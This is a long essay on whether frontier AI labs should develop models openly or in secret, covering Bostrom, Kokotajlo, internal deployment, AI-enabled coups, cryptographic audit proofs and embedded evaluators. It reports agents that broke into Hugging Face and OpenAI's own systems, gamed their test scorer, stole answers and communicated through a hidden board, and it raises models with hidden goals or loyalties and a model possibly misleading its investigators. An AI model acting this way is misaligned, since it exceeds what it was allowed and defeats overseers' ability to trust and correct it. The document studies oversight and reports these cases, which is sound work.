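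Bostrom and his co-authors admit that a good deal of progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, which is awkward for their proposal. One reply is that a group that holds back by mistake can publish later, but it can't take back a publication. That is a good reason to wait a few weeks and ask others, but a much weaker reason to wait for years, since people remain exposed to the flaw in the meantime.

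Someone acting alone can also limit what they reveal. On 30 November, before most people could read Anthropic's papers, Kobeissi posted that he didn't believe the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum as they currently work. This reassured people who had spent the weekend worrying and gave attackers nothing to use.

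## Secret development as a risk in itself

The usual case for holding something back compares what attackers and defenders would each do with it. But secrecy can also do harm when no outsider would misuse anything. That argument has three premises:

1. A small team working in secret makes mistakes that outsiders would have caught.
2. If the team's system is powerful enough, the few people who control it gain power that nobody else can match.
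3. The people who judge the system too dangerous to share profit from not sharing it, and outsiders can't check their reasons.

A remedy for one of these problems may not fix another. For example, outside reviewers could catch a company's mistakes without reducing its power.

### What a lab can be open about

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness as several separate choices. A lab could publish its safety methods and keep its code private, or the reverse. He thought almost any kind of openness would do more good than harm in the near term, because code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy.

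He was less sure about a law or custom that forces companies to publish. A company that can't profit from its ideas may spend less on research, but researchers would also waste less time repeating each other's work. A lab that chooses to publish mostly avoids the first problem, and it can hire better people because researchers build their reputations by publishing.

In the long run, when someone is close to building AI far more capable than people, he expected the kinds of openness to have different effects:

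| What the lab shares | Bostrom's long-run assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Brings competitors closer together, which makes it harder for the leader to slow down for safety |
| Safety methods | Good, as long as sharing them doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals who trust the leader have less reason to cut corners |

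Bostrom also lists data but doesn't assess it separately. He expects labs with the same algorithms to differ mainly in their data and computing power, so sharing data would presumably narrow the gap between them further.

### Why a close race is dangerous

Suppose, as Bostrom does, that a lab needs six more months to make its system controllable after the system works. A lab with a one-year lead can do that work and still be six months ahead, but a lab with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, possibly behind a competitor that skipped the work. The same problem comes up if the safe version of a system is much slower than the unsafe one, since only a lab with a large lead could run it and stay ahead.

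Publishing science and code shrinks these leads. It also adds competitors, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Publishing a safety method doesn't have to shrink a lab's lead, because a rival can use it to make its own system safer without making it much more capable. Bostrom speculates that outsiders may also be more useful for safety than for capability. A lab finds out that it has overrated its model's skill when the model fails at a task, but it may not find out that it has overrated the model's safety until there is an accident. This fits the Amsterdam case, where outsiders checked how the city's model treated parents, which the city itself had never done.

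Bostrom thought openness would make it less likely that one developer keeps the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. But a lab can publish while its models are weak and stop when they become powerful, and OpenAI now keeps its strongest models closed. Stopping at that point would preserve the early benefits of openness and avoid the dangerous race at the end, but it would also mean that the lab's early openness was never a reliable promise to share its later work.

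Sharing algorithms also doesn't spread power evenly. If everybody has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, mostly governments and companies that are already rich. If the last obstacle is a single clever idea, a small group could add it to everything others have published and overtake them all. Bostrom didn't claim to know which is more likely.

He also doubted that having many AI systems would keep any one of them in check, because labs that share code may build similar systems with the same fault. He tentatively concluded that openness about science and code could increase the risk of catastrophe near the end of the race, while letting outsiders work on safety and see a lab's plans would help. He added that early openness does less harm, because findings published long before the critical stage would have spread by then anyway. It was easier in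 2017 than it is now to assume that the critical stage was far off.

### Kokotajlo changes his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used to think openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He explained why he changed his mind in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that at least matches the best human experts at every kind of mental work.

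Kokotajlo expects the first company to build AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to develop even better systems. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Perhaps a few dozen people would check whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a system that doesn't have the goals its makers intended, run by people who believe it does. If they are right about its goals, they would hold unprecedented power.

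A small group of reviewers is more likely to miss a serious fault. If each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of noticing it, thirty reviewers have a 26% chance of finding it between them, and 300 have a 95% chance. Thirty colleagues who use the same methods and face the same deadline are likely to miss the same things, so their chance would be lower than 26%. Outsiders help partly because they are less likely to share those blind spots. But finding the fault isn't enough, and Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions.

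He now thinks rivals in the race are already going about as fast as they can, so news of a breakthrough wouldn't speed them up much. He also expects China's government to find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from the US Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

This is the weakest part of his argument. A large intelligence service may well know what is happening inside an American lab, but smaller American companies and most open-weight developers don't have spies. They could learn that an approach works from an announcement, as the people who copied GPT-2 did. Even a rival that is already working as hard as it can will make faster progress if it is told which approach to pursue.

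### Models that only their makers use

A company doesn't have to reach AGI to have a model that only its own staff can use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this *internal deployment* in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They expect it to become more common because the most valuable use of an advanced model may be AI research. A company that sells the model shares some of that benefit with competitors, whereas one that keeps it can use it to build the next model sooner and pull further ahead.

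If a company develops advanced AI in secret, a model might pursue hidden goals of its own while doing research on its successors, and gain access to more and more of the company's systems. Or the model might do exactly what the company wants, and the company might become extremely powerful before governments notice.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why governments might not notice problems with a model that only a company's staff use. Users of a released model run into its problems and complain publicly, and the company often responds. An internal model gets no such public feedback, and most duties to disclose begin at release.

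The report by Stix and colleagues predates most of the evidence. In 2026, unreleased Claude models helped find Anthropic's quantum method for attacking structured lattices, so at least one company has made important discoveries with models that outsiders couldn't yet use. In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a company's own use of its models can hurt outsiders. The break-in isn't evidence that secrecy was the cause, because a more open lab could have had the same accident.

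Closing the gap may not always require new laws. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. They also looked at other dangerous research, including work on pathogens and new chemicals, and found recurring requirements to evaluate risks, share safety-critical information and limit who can use the material inside an organisation.

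One recommendation for AI is that companies tell selected staff and government agencies what an internal model can do and how they tested it. This might catch mistakes without helping competitors. It protects less well against a few people gaining too much power, because in Kokotajlo's scenario some of those people work for the government.

### Power without followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses the danger of concentrated power. So far, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused to take part. AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle.

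The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that openly obey only one leader. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into models that the army and government then adopt. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone able to oppose it.

Secrecy is essential to the second route and very helpful to the third. Inspecting the finished model might also miss a hidden loyalty, as it would miss the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues in some small networks. The way a company trains a model therefore deserves scrutiny as well as the model it delivers.

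Publishing the weights of the strongest model would end one group's exclusive access, but it would also give the model to every other group with the same ambition. Davidson and his co-authors prefer to give several independent institutions access, so that each can check the others. Their argument depends on AI becoming able to replace the people a coup needs, so it is not evidence that ordinary trade secrets threaten democracy today.

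### The case for locking the doors

In *Lock down the labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies are far too easy to steal from. He wants to protect model weights, because a thief who copies the file gets the finished system. He also wants to protect what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that let a lab train a better model with the same computing power.

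He estimates that such discoveries improve efficiency a little over threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a lab would get as much from its computers as it would once have got from a hundred times as many. A rival that stole all of those discoveries would gain the same advantage at once. By comparison, he estimates that American restrictions on chip sales perhaps triple what Chinese labs pay for computing.

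Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for the same reason as Bostrom. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could slow down to make its systems safe, but with one or two months it would have to race. On this view, secrecy protects safety because it preserves the option to stop.

He also draws on the history of the atomic bomb, but takes the opposite lesson from it. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission, in case the Nazis used it. Most resisted at first but eventually agreed. The two examples are consistent, because it can be sensible for physicists to hide measurements from an enemy in wartime and still be a bad idea to hide a whole weapons programme from the elected body that pays for it.

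Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that Aschenbrenner's confidence that AGI is near rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also predicted that open models would fall much further behind closed ones within a couple of years unless the labs' secrets leaked. In early 2026, open models trailed by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's index. The secrets may have leaked, but other developers may instead have made the same discoveries themselves or trained their models on the answers of closed ones, neither of which requires spying. If other developers caught up in these ways, tighter security at the labs would protect less than he hoped.

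Heavy security also has drawbacks. It would mean vetting and monitoring staff, and limiting the details of each discovery to the few dozen people who need them. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to stop a government would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities research.

### Guarding methods and publishing results

Much of what Aschenbrenner wants to hide is different from what Kokotajlo wants to publish. A thief wants weights and training methods. A citizen who wants to know whether a company is taking reckless risks needs to know what its best model can do, what the company uses it for, and why the company believes it is safe. Kokotajlo himself proposes keeping the weights from terrorists while doing the following:

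- publishing the scores of the company's best internal model once it passes an agreed level;
- giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, through an API, to every model the company still uses internally;
- publishing a *safety case*, a written argument that the system isn't endangering the public, and keeping it up to date;
- letting employees criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission.

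A company could do most of this and still protect its secrets, but some conflicts remain. Rivals who see high scores learn that a goal is within reach, even if they don't learn how to get there. Ten thousand people with access to a model could use its answers to train a competing model unless the company monitors use well. And a convincing safety case may have to describe how the company trained the model, which is what Aschenbrenner wants to protect. The company could leave those parts out, but readers would then have to trust it unless someone, such as an evaluator embedded in the company, can check them.

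The last proposal is the hardest to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's. He wants the government's help with security partly because it can threaten people with prison for leaking secrets. An employee who faces that threat may stay quiet about a safety problem, especially if describing it means mentioning how the model works. The law would need a clear exception for such warnings, and someone other than the company would have to decide what the exception covers.

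Even if all of this works, it mainly reduces mistakes. A secret seizure of power would be harder because the public would know how powerful the company had become, but voters, courts and legislators would still need the power to act on what they learned.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, companies argued publicly about these questions. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research through *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another).

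Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia's copy, 2026) on 24 July. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, and the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft's version (2026).

The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks, since a developer loses control of them and nobody can easily trace the modified versions. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" all the same. Part of their case is that startups and universities could build on good models cheaply. Their argument about concentration goes like this:

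1. Closed models aren't safe just because they are closed. Criminals can break into them or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.
2. If only a few closed models have advanced capabilities, each becomes a single point of failure, and a few companies control a critical technology.
3. Open weights let many more people examine models, fix weaknesses and compete.
4. So restricting open weights could make AI less safe.

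A business that depends on one closed provider is stuck if that provider fails or raises its prices, while a business with its own copy of a model can carry on. But an open model can also be a single point of failure. If thousands of companies download the same one, they all get the same faults. Bostrom gave a similar warning about labs that share code.

The third premise is true only of the models that companies release. The signatories ask for permission to publish weights, but none of them promises to publish its best model. Google and OpenAI can sign the letter and still keep their strongest models private, and Meta can again release one model while holding back a better one, as it did in October. So the letter addresses concentration in the AI market, where cheap and fairly good alternatives make a difference. It does much less to address Kokotajlo's worry about a small group with a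 system far better than anything the public can download.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the Anthropic website that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described those without dangerous capabilities as a "public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. He thinks the worst model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His second fear is misuse, and here he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones. But he rejects a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to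 be the ones planning attacks.

He proposes instead that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights increase competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the reverse, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting the public would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions, which is better than assuming the answer. But the tests could favor closed models. If they account for people stripping the safeguards from an open model, a closed model could pass where an equally capable open one fails. Amodei can therefore truthfully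 say that he opposes a ban on open weights as a category and still support a rule that would keep the most capable ones off the internet.

His reply also doesn't fully address secret development. He wants tests before release, but these wouldn't apply to a company that never releases its model. His measures on chips are meant to deal with China's secret models, and he proposes nothing comparable for American ones. He doesn't discuss whether a few American companies, including his own, could become too powerful. The signatories worry about power concentrated in companies like Anthropic, while he worries about its concentration in governments like China's.

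### Who profits

Every major party to the dispute had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models that are nearly as good threaten that business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. Anthropic also had a grievance against Moonshot, which was accused of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denies this, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*.

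Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and says this was never his goal. His rejection of the ban counts in his favour, because the ban would probably help Anthropic. But two of the measures he supports, on chips and distillation, would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

The signatories' interests are just as clear. Bostrom pointed out that a company can profit from free ideas if it owns something they make more valuable, such as a software firm that gives away its program and sells technical support. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and would lose sales under Amodei's proposal to keep chips out of China. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, Hugging Face hosts the models, and many of the startups on the list would pay more for AI without open models. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*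 (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor, so Amazon had a financial interest on both sides.

The motives of OpenAI and Google are harder to judge. Before they signed, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named them, with Anthropic, as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Their signatures therefore look like evidence of sincerity, but the evidence is fairly weak because signing committed them to nothing and both already publish some smaller models.

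Self-interest doesn't make either side's arguments wrong. Anyone can examine the claim that open weights increase competition, whoever makes it. Self-interest matters much more when outsiders have to take a company's word, for example when it says that an unreleased model is too dangerous to share. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to find it safe, and OpenAI judged gpt-oss against its own threshold. Who runs Amodei's mandatory tests is therefore critical, but he doesn't specify it. If developers test their own models, they will still have a financial interest in the results.

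## Inspection without publication

A company can let a few outsiders inspect its model without publishing it. They could examine the weights, training records and test results, on condition that they keep the details private and publish their conclusions. The public would then have much of the assurance that publication gives, without criminals or rivals getting a copy of the model. This works only if the inspectors see enough to find the faults, the model they inspect is the one people use, and readers have good reason to believe the report.

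### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Structured access is a controlled interaction between a model and its user. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) divides the controls into two kinds. *Use controls* govern who can use the model and what they can do with it, for example by vetting customers or blocking certain requests. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop people from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version.

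Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Withholding part of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by releasing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, people can use the tool without receiving the information needed to copy it.

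Inspectors can use the same arrangement. Shevlane suggests letting academics run interpretability tests on a private model remotely, so that they can learn how it works in general without being able to rebuild it. He also says that regulators or other bodies could decide who gets access instead of companies.

### The five parts of structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a related idea, *structured transparency*, which a system has to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, shows whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it.

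The paper divides structured transparency into five components and illustrates each with a letter. The last column applies them to an AI audit.

| Component | What it guarantees | In a letter | In an AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The envelope | The company runs the auditor's test without seeing the questions |
| Output privacy | Readers can't work back from the result to the secrets behind it | The writer leaves sensitive details out | The published scores don't reveal how the company trained the model |
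| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature | The auditor confirms that the weights belong to the model in use |
| Output verification | Someone can check the processing | The wax seal | Outsiders confirm that the scores came from the agreed tests |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules without the agreement of those concerned | A safe with a combination only the recipient knows | The company can't narrow the auditor's right to publish halfway through |

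Amsterdam's arrangement with the journalists provided input privacy because they never saw the applicants' records, but it lacked output verification, so they had to trust the city's totals.

Trask and colleagues also explain why people often share everything or nothing. Anyone who receives information can copy it, and it's hard to share one fact without revealing others. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age, for example, also reveals their address. An independent inspector can look at everything and report only the relevant fact, but then somebody has to watch the inspector. Trask and colleagues call this the *recursive oversight problem*. Cryptography could help by replacing some of the trust in the inspector with proofs that anyone can check.

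### Committing to the weights

One such scheme has three steps. First, the developer publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to its weights. To make it, the developer adds a secret random number to the weights file and runs the result through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights, and there is no known practical way to find different weights that give the same string.

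The commitment shows that the developer had settled on a particular set of weights by a certain date. It doesn't show that the model is safe, or that anyone uses it. A company could commit to a harmless model and serve its customers a different one.

### The audit in a sealed environment

Next, an auditor examines the weights somewhere the company can stop them from leaking, such as a guarded room on its premises. The auditor first computes the string from the weights and checks it against the published one, to confirm that the model being audited is the committed one.

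Hardware can help keep the inspected material secret. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model's weights, the test code and the test questions into a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory. The hardware then signs the results for a public registry. The researchers built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1.

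Sealed testing can also hide the test questions from the developer, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes a post on confidential benchmarks by Google DeepMind researchers: "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

The signed result shows that these weights got these scores on these tests, provided the chip is secure. It doesn't show that the tests were good, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor could pass all of them.

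Some questions can be answered without a human auditor. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers can prove mathematically that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a method that lets an outsider request any calculation on the training data and weights and receive the answer with proof that it is correct. Beyond that, the outsider learns the architecture but nothing else about the weights or data. The method can't detect tampering with the data before training, and like any proof of something chosen in advance, it can't replace open-ended inspection.

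### Proving which model answered

In the last step, the company proves that the model answering the public is the one the auditor saw. It uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement is true without showing them the evidence. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out the properties such a proof needs:

- *Completeness*: an honest company can always produce a proof that the checker accepts.
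- *Soundness*: a company that used other weights has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
- *Zero knowledge*: the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

The proof shows that running the committed weights on a given request produced a given answer. If the commitment matches the one the auditor checked, the user knows that the audited model produced the answer.

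Companies have a financial reason to cheat. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists savings that customers would struggle to notice, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, rounding the weights more coarsely, or cutting short the model's reasoning. Any of these could also make the audit irrelevant, since a model with coarser weights, for example, may not behave like the one the auditor tested.

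Song's own scheme commits the company to the hidden instructions and number formats as well as the weights. To save time, it checks only randomly chosen blocks of the calculation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. With half the work wrong and 105 checks, the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if the company made 2⁶⁴ attempts at a proof, the chance that one would pass with that much wrong work is about 2⁻⁴¹.

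But at that setting, a company could skip just under half the work in every answer without risk of failing the check. Song argues that realistic cheats are cruder, since a company that swaps in a cheaper model gets nearly every block wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the work would require 691 checks in each of three groups instead of 105 and make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

### What a proof costs

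Making a proof still takes much longer than producing the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. The proof took 388 seconds to make and about 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method takes milliseconds but relies on weaker security assumptions.

Newer systems produce proofs much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by proving time per weight and per token. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on a model with 13 billion weights. Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a model with 32 billion, but part of the speedup came from a faster chip, and its proofs aren't yet zero-knowledge. FlashProve, whose proofs are zero-knowledge, took 0.56 picoseconds, counting only the weights the model used.

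If a leading model uses 100 billion weights for each token, a proof covering 1,000 tokens would take 0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹¹ × 1,000 = 56 seconds on one high-end graphics chip at FlashProve's rate. The real figure could be quite different, because the leading closed developers don't disclose the size of their models, and long conversations take longer to prove per token.

Song also objects that FlashProve and similar systems prove the calculations of a version of the model converted to whole numbers, whereas companies run one with decimals. The two can give different answers, so an honest company might be unable to prove what it did. Song's system avoids the conversion, but it needed 450 seconds of graphics-chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. On a model with 30 billion, it has proved only part of the calculation, with the relevant weights visible. The system is the work of one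 independent researcher, who has not finished the argument that its fastest version reveals nothing.

Nobody seems to have shown that a company could afford to prove every answer from a leading model, but it may not have to. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge auditing suits audits on demand, while sampling is better for a constant stream of requests and secure hardware is better where people are willing to trust it. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, outsiders who demanded proofs for 500 randomly chosen answers would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of catching it.

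Even if proofs were easy to produce, they would cover only the answers that outsiders receive. A model that a company uses only for its own research, the kind that worries Kokotajlo most, has no customers to demand a proof, so someone has to inspect it inside the company.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, went inside OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days there over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their access in detail. They had:

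- about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did, including their unedited reasoning;
- over 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents had secretly used to communicate;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- roughly $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse all this.

Access to the transcripts was valuable because they gave evidence of why the agents acted as they did, while Hugging Face's own records could show only what they did. The team concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer for their hacking test worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim.

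But the researchers couldn't question the main model involved, which ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. The visiting researchers also couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set after they pointed out the gaps.

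The agreement limited them to seven questions about the attack. It excluded how training had led to the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened, whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. A day before the agreement, METR had published its view that such an investigation should include root causes and planned fixes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

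OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. In return, the researchers could describe the terms of their access and say whether the cuts mattered. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text.

The weakest part of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues is how they read the transcripts. There was far too much text for three people, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5% of the attackers. The model's reports contained errors that the team took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent under investigation. The team says it can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them.

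### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that earlier in the negotiations, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

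Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk teams, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This is the highest of three access levels. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

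OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the larger projects, in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. The two arrangements differ quite a lot:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
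|---|---|---|
| Access | Office space, company hardware and internal systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the restricted categories | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must be told before substantive talks with anyone else |
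| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that this covers less than METR proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

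This falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

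Anthropic has come much closer, though so far with only one evaluator at the top level. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's list of its work. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025, so these two reviews alone don't show how much the new access adds.

### What the law lets companies keep back

Both companies offered this access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Laws in the United States and Europe set some minimum requirements, mostly for disclosure.

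California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new leading model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

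A developer can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it was removed to protect the public or just to save the company embarrassment.

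SB 53 also covers models that only a company's own staff use. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is progress in overseeing secret development, but the company writes the summary and the public doesn't see it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor with the full text could judge whether a company's redactions were reasonable, which a reader of the published version can't do.

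The EU's AI Act divides information by audience. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models prepare technical documentation that regulators can request, give other information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Regulators must keep trade secrets confidential.

Developers don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or other businesses if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They still need a copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with *systemic risk*. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category.

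The exemption is sensible for small models, since the paperwork could deter volunteers and universities from publishing at all. But it is partly based on the assumption that the weights can replace the documentation, and the weights don't show how a developer trained the model or which tests the model failed.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can use these powers when the documents a developer has sent are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The developer can't choose its inspector or decide which questions are out of scope.

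### Who watches the auditor

The main objection to inspection without publication is that it requires people to trust the auditor instead of the developer. A reader who doubts a report can repeat the test if anyone can download the model, but not if only an auditor such as METR has access to it.

Trusting the auditor instead of the developer is an improvement only if the auditor has less reason to mislead people, which depends partly on money. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

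METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, only free use of its model. Even so, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a paid auditor would face at least as much pressure and might not disclose it.

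Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose theirs. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the resulting relationship as lopsided.

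One reply to the objection is to use several independent auditors. If three groups with different methods and different funders examine the same model and agree, a reader has much less reason to suspect error or favouritism. But OpenAI's four assessors don't provide this check. Each examines a different subject, so if Transluce misses a weakness in OpenAI's tests, Goodfire probably won't be looking there.

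More auditors also means more places from which secrets can leak. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor who works only on the company's premises, with the company's hardware, is a smaller risk, but the company can watch what the auditor does.

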